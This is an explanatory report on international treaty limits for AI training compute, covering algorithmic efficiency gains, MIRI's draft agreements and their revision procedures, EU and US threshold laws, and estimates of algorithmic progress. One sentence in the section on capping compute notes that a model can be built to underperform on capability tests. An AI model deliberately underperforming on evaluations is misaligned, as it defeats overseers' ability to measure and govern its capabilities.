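# Delegated authority to revise AI compute limits under an international treaty

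## What does a compute limit in a treaty do, and why would it need revising?

A compute limit forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Under a treaty, each member state would have to enforce that ban against the companies, laboratories and public bodies on its territory. No such treaty is in force, but drafts exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, has written an illustrative agreement, and its paper *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasons for the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Training methods improve, so a model that stays under a fixed limit can be more capable each year. The members would therefore need some way to change the limit after the treaty has entered into force.

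### Training compute and FLOP

Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting the numerical values inside it, called parameters, to improve its predictions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with fractional parts.

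FLOP counts the total operations a computer performs, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares to the distance a car has travelled. Speed is measured in FLOP per second. One A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that this adds up to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A single A100 would need about a century to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so developers run thousands of chips at once. MIRI estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP training run costs around a million dollars and that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as much compute.

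Some laws already use compute thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, developers who train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must meet notification, testing and reporting requirements. A compute limit is stricter because it bans all training above the threshold.

### Why drafters cap compute and not capability

The drafters fear dangerous capabilities, so a cap on capability would be the natural rule, and MIRI would prefer one in principle. But nobody knows what a model can do until after its training, when it may be too late to contain it. Developers can estimate training compute in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and they already do so to plan their budgets.

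Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used, because the operations run on physical chips and the companies running them can confirm a customer's usage without seeing the model's design or data. Capability tests are much easier to dispute. Heim and Koessler point out that testers can rarely prove that a model lacks a capability, and that a developer can choose favourable tests or build a model that underperforms on them. By contrast, a developer who cuts training compute while keeping the same methods does get a weaker model.

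However, compute is only loosely linked to danger. More compute lowers a model's loss, or prediction error, and researchers have measured this relationship closely enough to speak of "scaling laws". Lower loss tends to bring more capability, though sometimes in jumps. More capability tends to bring more risk, though that also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk because none of these three links is tight.

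The link between training compute and capability has loosened since Heim and Koessler wrote. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pre-training (the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from raw data) made up 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its threshold. Developers now also rely on synthetic data, on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and on a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same loss after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own capability index. A treaty that counted only pre-training would miss gains like these. Heim and Koessler recommended counting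 only pre-training, partly because later stages then added about 1% in the usual case. That reason is now weaker, and the EU's law already counts the later stages.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The very strongest may have used more. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own can miss capable models, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had supported that threshold as a starting point for a Californian law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵.

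Pre-training loss is a possible alternative to compute as the quantity a treaty limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits on it, which would capture better algorithms as well as more compute. Responding for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, so a cap on loss could push developers to do more reinforcement learning. A treaty would face the further problem that inspectors cannot determine a model's loss by counting chips.

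Compute remains the more workable measure for a rule that has to apply before training starts. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter that picks out models for closer study, generally leaving the decision on safeguards to later tests. A ban relies on compute more heavily, because there is no later test and the limit alone determines whether a model may be trained. MIRI accepts that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, so it sets the limit well below the compute used for today's leading models, but that margin shrinks as methods improve.

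### How a fixed limit loses force

Researchers describe the shrinkage with the idea of effective compute. It is the amount of compute that a developer would have needed, using the methods of a chosen base year, to get a model that performs equally well:

E = C × A

Here C is the training compute actually used, and A is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year, when A equals 1. Suppose that efficiency triples every year, a rate that MIRI takes from earlier research and thinks may now be too low. After t years A is 3ᵗ, and a developer who trains exactly at a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP gets the following:

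| Years after the base year | Efficiency gain A | Effective compute of a 10²⁴ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 27 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |

If efficiency triples each year, a developer that stays within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can, after three years, train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. The treaty then permits a model it once banned. To hold effective compute at its original level, the members would have to divide the limit by 27, to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. The size of the cut depends heavily on the rate, since the three-year gain would be 8-fold if efficiency only doubled each year and 216-fold if it rose sixfold each year.

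MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after publication, and at a threefold annual rate the limit would already have weakened by a factor of three to nine by then. Once in force, the treaty could slow this weakening. MIRI's draft also restricts research into better algorithms, and inspectors would check that approved training runs use only methods that existed before the agreement. If those controls worked, A would grow slowly and the limit would need few changes. The table would be more accurate if research continued in secret or the treaty contained no such controls.

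Effective compute is hard to measure because the value of A depends on which performance test the analyst picks and on the size of the training run. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the effect of size with invented numbers: one technique might save a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against writing effective compute into law for now, because there is no agreed method for measuring it and outsiders have too little access to the models. A treaty can still state its limit in plain FLOP, which inspectors can count, and members can use estimates of A as evidence when they reconsider the limit.

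Studies showing that models just above the limit are harmless would also be a reason to revise it, in this case upward, as would better defences against misuse. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the efficiency gain as an upper bound on how fast a threshold may need to fall.

### Why lists of chips and equipment age too

Inspectors can verify a compute limit only if they know where the chips are. A treaty therefore also needs a list of the chips, chip clusters and chipmaking machines its rules cover. These lists become obsolete as hardware changes.

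A rule that counts chips becomes looser as chips get faster. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which works out at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, about three times the speed of the A100. A rule written with the A100 in mind that exempted clusters of up to 50 chips would therefore allow about three times as much computing once owners switched to H100s. Drafters can avoid this by counting in H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one H100, but somebody must then set the conversion rate for each new chip. Definitions can also become outdated as designs change. A list that names graphics processors leaves out chips built for a single kind of algorithm, a definition that mentions only floating-point operations would miss training in whole-number arithmetic, and an old technical description may not cover new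 chipmaking machines.

Hardware also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. Cheaper chips let more people afford a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes such runs harder to police, though no more dangerous in themselves. Over five years, that rate combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of about 1,270. CNAS, a Washington think tank, arrived at a similar figure of roughly 1,000. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

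### How states ordinarily change a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published in 1980, contains the general rules. States usually join a treaty in two steps, signature and then ratification. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to its terms, but the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound. In many countries the legislature has to approve first, which can take years. The treaty enters into force on the date, or after the number of ratifications, that its text specifies.

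Treaty drafters often put technical material, such as numbers and lists, in an annex. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention treats annexes as part of the treaty's text, so changing a compute limit in an annex requires a formal amendment, just as it would in the main articles, unless the treaty provides another procedure.

An amendment is, in effect, a new agreement among the same states. Under Article 40, every party must receive notice of a proposed amendment and may take part in negotiating it. Under the article's fourth paragraph, the amendment does not bind a party that does not accept it, and the old text continues to apply between that party and the others.

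Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and its members negotiate an amendment to lower it to 10²³. States A and B ratify the amendment, but state C does not. A and B are now bound to each other by the lower limit, while C may still license runs ten times larger. A developer who dislikes the new rule can move to C, and A and B have a reason to regret ratifying. This is a serious defect for a limit that protects only if it holds everywhere.

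The other defect is delay, which can last for years, as it did with the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. States adopted that treaty in 1979 to protect nuclear material during international transport. It did not cover power plants or material in domestic use and storage. Mondaq's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* recounts that several parties called for a change in 1999, and that the parties adopted an amendment by consensus on 8 July 2005. The amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties. World Nuclear News's *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016) reports that Nicaragua became the 102nd state to accept it on 8 April 2016, and that it entered into force a month later.

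So an amendment that no party had opposed took ten years and ten months to take effect. The United States, which was urging others to ratify, deposited its own ratification only in July 2015, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *Status of the 2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection* (2016). When the amendment took effect, it still did not bind about 50 of the convention's 152 parties. The IAEA decided to keep using the treaty's old title until every party had accepted the new text. OECD NEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* later listed 136 parties to the amendment.

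The nuclear amendment is a slow case and an imperfect comparison. It created new crimes and new duties to guard nuclear sites, and many states had to pass laws before they could ratify it. Changing one number would require less of them. But a compute limit needs to be revised quickly. If efficiency tripled every year, it would rise nearly 150,000-fold in the time the nuclear amendment took. That rate is unlikely to last a decade, but even two years of it, the time a quick ratification might take, would bring a ninefold rise.

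### Delegated revision

Article 40 applies "Unless the treaty otherwise provides", so drafters can include a clause that lets a treaty body, such as a conference of all the parties or a smaller council, change a named limit or list by its own decision. This is delegated revision. By ratifying the treaty, states consent in advance to changes made under the clause.

Under delegated revision, a state that does nothing is bound by the new limit from a date that the clause or the decision fixes in advance, whereas it would stay outside an ordinary amendment. The members can therefore move from one limit to the next on the same day, without waiting for the slowest legislature. Some treaties let a state opt out by objecting in time, but a state that does so recreates the split between A, B and C.

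A treaty body can revise only what the clause granting its authority covers. A body with authority to lower the compute limit could cut it from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP by its own decision, but requiring states to open their data centres to a new kind of inspection would still take an amendment and a fresh round of ratifications.

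## What do draft AI treaties and existing AI laws say about changing a threshold?

No treaty that limits training compute is in force, and the drafts written by researchers and campaigners differ sharply over who may change the limit. European Union and California laws use compute thresholds, and a US executive order did too until January 2025. None of these rules bans training, but their drafters also had to decide who may change the threshold.

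### Talks between the United States and China

Companies in the United States and China train most of the leading models, so a treaty without both countries would achieve little. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

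Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The presidents still disagreed on regulation, with Trump warning that rules could hamper innovation and Xi calling for human control of the technology (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

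None of these outcomes limits training. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement, from May 2026, outlines a series of steps toward verifiable limits. The two countries first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They then open secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and only after that negotiate the limits. The incident channel resembles one of these early steps, but the two governments have not announced that they will give advance notice of training runs.

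### The thresholds in MIRI's two drafts

MIRI published its first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of AI far more capable than humans. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented a revised version. The drafters call their numbers best guesses. Both drafts have the same thresholds:

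| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP that neither ban covers | Advance report and monitoring |
| Runs below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |

The 10²³ threshold deals mainly with models that developers trained before the treaty. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the trained parameters of many of them, so a treaty cannot stop people from using these models, but it can forbid large modifications.

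Both drafts also require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared and monitored facility. This figure depends on the FLOP thresholds. If a treaty body cut the main limit tenfold but left the cluster size unchanged, the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could reach the limit in 73 days instead of two years. Both drafts allow the same officials to change the cluster size and the FLOP thresholds.

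### Who decides on a change

The drafts create similar institutions but distribute power very differently. Each has an executive council of governments and a technical staff led by a Director-General, whom the council appoints for four years.

| Matter | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, which may admit others |
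| Routine change to a threshold | Council majority, if 24 hours bring no consensus | Technical body, subject to a veto by any council member |
| Emergency change | Director-General alone for 30 days, then council majority | Director-General alone for 30 days, then approval by every council member |
| Exemption for a type of training | Two-thirds of the council | Technical body, subject to a veto by any council member |
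| Amendment | No party may reject it | Consensus of the council |

Under Article III of the September draft, the Director-General proposes a change and the council tries to reach consensus. If the council doesn't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of members present and voting. The council has fifteen members and a quorum of ten, so a change needs eight votes if all fifteen vote and six if only ten do. The five permanent members have guaranteed seats but no veto, so the council could lower the limit even if both the United States and China objected.

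Under this draft, exempting activities such as medical AI or safety testing from the limit takes a two-thirds vote of the council, or ten members, while raising the limit for everybody takes only a simple majority, or eight. A government that wanted to train one large medical model might therefore find it easier to win a higher general limit than an exemption. The drafters probably did not intend this, and a negotiated text would have to correct it.

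In the November draft, the council starts with two members, each of which can veto any decision by the technical staff, called the Coalition Technical Body. Each new council member would also have a veto. Scher and colleagues explain that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to approve a change. States outside the council have no vote on a threshold, although the council may invite some of them to its discussions.

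The draft is less clear about what happens if the council does nothing about a routine change. Article III describes the technical body as proposing changes, which suggests that somebody must approve them. Under Articles IV and XIV, the body may make the change itself, subject to veto, which suggests that the change stands unless the United States or China objects. The draft also sets no deadline for a veto. Companies planning training runs would need one to know when a new limit is final.

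The November draft also lets either the United States or China tighten the rules without any revision. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either side may refuse. If the United States told its inspectors to reject every run above 10²³ FLOP, the effective limit would fall tenfold for all members. Under the September draft, the treaty's own agency reviews planned runs, and there is no national veto. A run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend its review as often as it likes.

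### The 30-day emergency power

Both drafts let the Director-General change a threshold immediately, without first asking the council, where "inaction poses a security risk". The power covers the FLOP thresholds, the size at which clusters need monitoring, and the boundary between permitted and restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

If the council debated a lower limit slowly, a developer who heard about it could start a training run at once and finish before the vote. A thousand H100s complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days at full speed, or in a little over three weeks at half speed.

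Suppose that on 1 March inspectors discover a training method that achieves the same capability with a tenth of the compute, and the Director-General lowers the limit that day from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. Under the September draft, the council can keep the lower limit in place by eight votes to seven, even if the United States and China both vote against it. Under the November draft, both governments must agree. If either refuses, the limit returns to 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of the month, even though the new method still exists.

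Neither draft bars the Director-General from reissuing an emergency change on the thirty-first day, so repeated renewals could keep it in effect indefinitely. The November draft also leaves unclear whether its two governments must wait thirty days before blocking a change. One clause keeps an emergency change in effect for that period, while another gives every council member a veto over the technical body's decisions. If the veto applies immediately, either government could end an emergency change before the thirty days are over.

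Both drafts also lack a transitional rule for training already under way. Under Article IV, a state that discovers a run above the threshold must halt it, and the run may resume only with the treaty agency's approval. Read literally, this would stop a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP that inspectors had approved a week before the threshold was lowered. A security emergency may require such a halt, but companies would want to know beforehand who bears the cost.

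### Amendments and delegated changes

Article XIV of each draft distinguishes amendments, which revise the main text, including an article's purpose, from changes to "specific definitions and implementation methods", which the treaty's officials may make on their own authority. The thresholds are in the articles themselves, but Articles III and IV expressly allow officials to change them without an amendment.

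The September draft makes amendments very hard. Any party may propose one, but a third of the parties must support considering it, and then every party must accept it. If the council recommends the proposal to all parties, it can pass more quickly, provided no party rejects it within 90 days. Both routes avoid the split between parties that accept an amendment and those that don't, which the Vienna Convention's default rule allows. But they also let a single state block an amendment, while six council members may be able to change the compute limit.

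In the November draft, an amendment takes effect once the council members agree. The council must send the proposal and its reasons to all parties. Other states may recommend amendments but cannot vote on them. The United States and China could therefore rewrite every other member's duties. Amendments would be much faster than under the September draft, but these two governments would have far more power over the rest.

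Under both drafts, a cut from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP is clearly a delegated change, and a new voting rule clearly requires an amendment. But neither draft limits the size of a delegated change. A cut to 10²⁰ FLOP would ban almost all training of large models, and a government could argue that this alters the purpose of Article IV. Neither draft names a court or panel specifically to decide whether a change has gone too far, though states could bring a dispute to the council that approved the change.

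### Evidence and equipment lists

Article XIII of both drafts lets the treaty's agency test models that developers have trained within the limits, and the results inform any revision of the thresholds. Scher and colleagues expect algorithms to keep improving somewhat even if the treaty bans research into them. They want inspectors to learn from medium-sized training runs how capable a model can be with a given amount of compute. They also want testers to watch for new prompting methods, which can make an old model perform much better without further training.

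Under the drafts, no result on these tests requires the Director-General to propose a lower limit, and no formula sets the size of the cut. Both drafts provide for a general review conference every three years, which is too infrequent for a limit that weakens every year, so most changes would have to be made through the routine and emergency powers.

Both drafts leave the precise definitions of chips and chipmaking equipment to unwritten annexes. In the September draft, a conference of all parties revises the annexes on the council's recommendation. Each party has one vote, but the draft does not specify what majority the conference needs. The council can also approve changes to "technical definitions", and the definition of an AI chip is surely one of these, so two different procedures can change it.

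The November draft drops the conference and has no separate procedure for annexes, so changes to an equipment list would presumably follow the routine procedure, in which the technical body acts and the council can veto. The emergency power in both drafts covers cluster size but does not expressly cover the list of chips or machines. Scher and colleagues reduce this problem by counting any chips that an owner could configure for AI towards the 16 H100-equivalents, even if they are not sold as AI chips.

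### Other treaty proposals

Other proposals give less detail about the procedure for changing a threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute. The treaty commits its members to negotiate the creation of an enforcement agency. Until that agency exists, members have no standing technical body to which they could delegate changes to the cap, so they would presumably have to agree on any change themselves.

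*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a starting limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's, and would let an international agency lower or raise it. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of Aguirre's limit, so the limit would initially bind few developers, if any. If efficiency tripled each year, a run at MIRI's limit would take a little over six years to match what a run of 10²⁷ FLOP could achieve at the start. Aguirre's agency would therefore have more reason to make large early cuts if it wanted to stop capabilities from advancing.

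*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan published by the campaign group ControlAI, combines national licensing with an international commission and several levels of compute threshold. Its drafters expect authorities to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. The plan covers institutions and policies in more detail than treaty clauses, and governments would still have to write much of the detailed procedure.

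*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which developers would have to accept audits of their models, security and management above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk were unacceptable. This treaty relies less on the exact threshold, because the threshold selects models for scrutiny and does not ban them. The institutes could still stop a dangerous model above an outdated threshold, but a model trained with less compute would escape the audits until somebody lowered it. The proposal promises a flexible structure, but that alone does not settle who would lower the threshold.

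### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the most complete procedure now in force. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which trigger extra duties. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the threshold when necessary to keep it in line with the state of the art. It names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

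The Commission makes such a change through a delegated act, a legal measure that amends or supplements minor parts of an EU law. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the delegated act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either institution can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law in all member states without a vote in any national parliament.

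An objection requires a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of the Council, so a few governments cannot stop a change. The two institutions can also revoke the Commission's power. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. The EU's founding treaties also allow legislators to delegate only the non-essential elements of a law.

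This procedure is faster than ratification but slower than MIRI's. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it rises by a factor of about 1.3 during a three-month objection period and 1.7 during a six-month one, and it also rises while the Commission prepares the act. This delay matters less in the EU because exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, without first changing the threshold, if the model's capabilities or impact are comparable, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data.

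The Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the 10²⁵ threshold, which still has the value that legislators chose in 2024. In July 2025, it set another number through guidelines, which treat 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model that generates text, speech, images or video counts as general-purpose. The Commission can revise these guidelines without giving Parliament or the Council three months to object, but the guidelines explain the law and do not bind the courts.

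### The United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 gave the Department of Commerce the power to change the order's reporting thresholds. Companies had to report to the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they used mainly biological sequence data. They also had to report very large computing clusters. These figures were provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The Secretary had to consult other departments, but Congress had no vote on the figures.

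In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models but raised the networking speed in the definition of a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The department had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Because the scheme rested on an executive order, neither updating a threshold nor abolishing the whole scheme required legislation.

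California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives officials no power to change its compute threshold. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

Every year the California Department of Technology must review the definitions in the law and recommend to the legislature whether to update them. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover their models, and whether outsiders can verify the measure. The department could take up Anthropic's recommendation of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the threshold would change only if the legislature passed a bill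 and the governor signed it.

California legislators had earlier tried to delegate more authority. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have fixed the compute threshold in the statute until 2027 and then let a state agency set it by regulation.

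## How fast do AI algorithms become more efficient, and how well is that known?

Most estimates show the training compute needed for a given level of performance falling several-fold each year, but the estimated rates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys estimates whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. In it, Anson Ho guesses that the true rate is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. At fiftyfold a year, a fixed compute limit would become 125,000 times looser in three years.

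Some of this spread reflects poor data. The rest arises because researchers measure different things under the same name.

### Reaching an old capability and reaching a new one

Catch-up progress means matching an existing model's capability with less compute. Researchers can measure it directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Progress at the frontier, where better methods produce models more capable than any before them, is harder to measure because researchers have to work out how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new capability. Nobody has used the old methods to reach that capability, so researchers usually train a series of smaller models with them and extrapolate.

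Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early catch-up estimate. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Hernandez and Brown warned that this figure may greatly understate progress because it leaves out gains made before AlexNet. With the methods of earlier decades, matching AlexNet's performance would have taken an astronomical amount of compute. They suggested that efficiency often improves faster before anyone reaches a capability than afterwards.

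Catch-up progress matters first for a limit as low as MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers who obey the limit would begin by reproducing capabilities that larger models had before the treaty, and members can use the catch-up rate to estimate how soon that would happen. Frontier progress becomes the main concern once models trained within the limit match the best pre-treaty models.

### Estimates from past models

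The threefold yearly rate that MIRI uses comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and others. They fitted a scaling law to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, with an added term for methods that improve steadily over time. The fit implied a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold.

This approach assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false. MIT researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too fast. The 2024 paper also assumed that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Ho's team tested versions of the formula without that assumption and judged the difference negligible, but later experiments have put that conclusion in doubt.

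Another weakness of the record is that no single benchmark covers a long period, because models score close to 100% on most benchmarks within a year or two. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark. Their method can compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

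To separate better methods from greater compute, Ho and colleagues used the equation

capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is training compute in FLOP, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. k was estimated from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. It averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

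The result is very sensitive to k. If b rises by 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 implies a 4.5-fold yearly gain, while a k of 0.12 implies a 12-fold gain. The three LLaMA families gave central estimates of 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold, with a combined error range of 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the newest family differed so much from the other two. When they used only the models with the best methods, which are not always the most capable, the estimate rose to 9-fold, with a range of 3 to 40.

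The same equation can be used to estimate what a cap on compute alone might achieve. The best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With compute held constant, better methods would still have added about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). On the central estimates, a treaty that froze compute but did not restrict research would slow progress by a little under half.

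### Estimates of catch-up

Recent catch-up estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training, the training that follows pre-training. For each of several capability levels, the paper measures how fast the minimum compute used to reach that level fell. The median decline across the levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold.

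Estimates for individual levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year. The highest is based on six models released over seven months. The writer therefore used the results to raise an earlier estimate of threefold progress, settling on 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* appeared in full on the forum LessWrong, where a reader objected that the result depended on two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the writer removed both, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the objection. The reader also pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to popular benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data, both of which make catch-up look faster than it is.

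Even so, the reader thought the threefold figure was too low. In September 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored 66 on the index that the writer used. The reader forecast that within a year someone would match that score with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. If so, a model trained with well under MIRI's limit would, within a year, roughly match the measured capability of one that exceeded it.

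### Experiments, and whether gains depend on scale

Experiments allow cleaner comparisons than the historical record because researchers can change one method at a time. But large training runs are expensive, so the experiments use small models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained language models with up to 29 million parameters. They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced, and removed later refinements from the Transformer to measure how much compute each one saved. At small scale, all the changes together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7. Adding generous outside estimates for changes they did not test, such as better data, brought the total to 76, compared with 22,000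 in the 2024 paper.

Gundlach and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach modest performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding level. Extending this trend to 2023 compute levels, about 10²² FLOP, gives a 352-fold advantage. A later correction to the balance between model size and training data also saves more compute in most large runs. With these two changes and several smaller ones, the reconstructed efficiency gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

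This reconstruction extrapolates far beyond the data. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the reconstruction depends on the trend holding for about five more orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data quality or reinforcement learning, and their account ends in 2023. The finding that gains depend on scale is better supported than the figure of 2.1.

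Their work also shows how much an estimate depends on the starting point. They consider a series of increasingly large models that use mixture of experts, a newer technique in which only part of the model processes each input. The efficiency gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. A treaty that took the methods of 2026 as its baseline would already include the Transformer, so the large historical gain from that invention would be of little use in predicting how fast the limit will weaken.

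*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, separates the effect of data from that of model design. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public data collections and public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, far less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. As in Gundlach's experiments, combining separately measured gains overstates their joint effect.

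| Source | What it measured | Yearly gain | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 1.5–64, according to Dwarkesh Podcast |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
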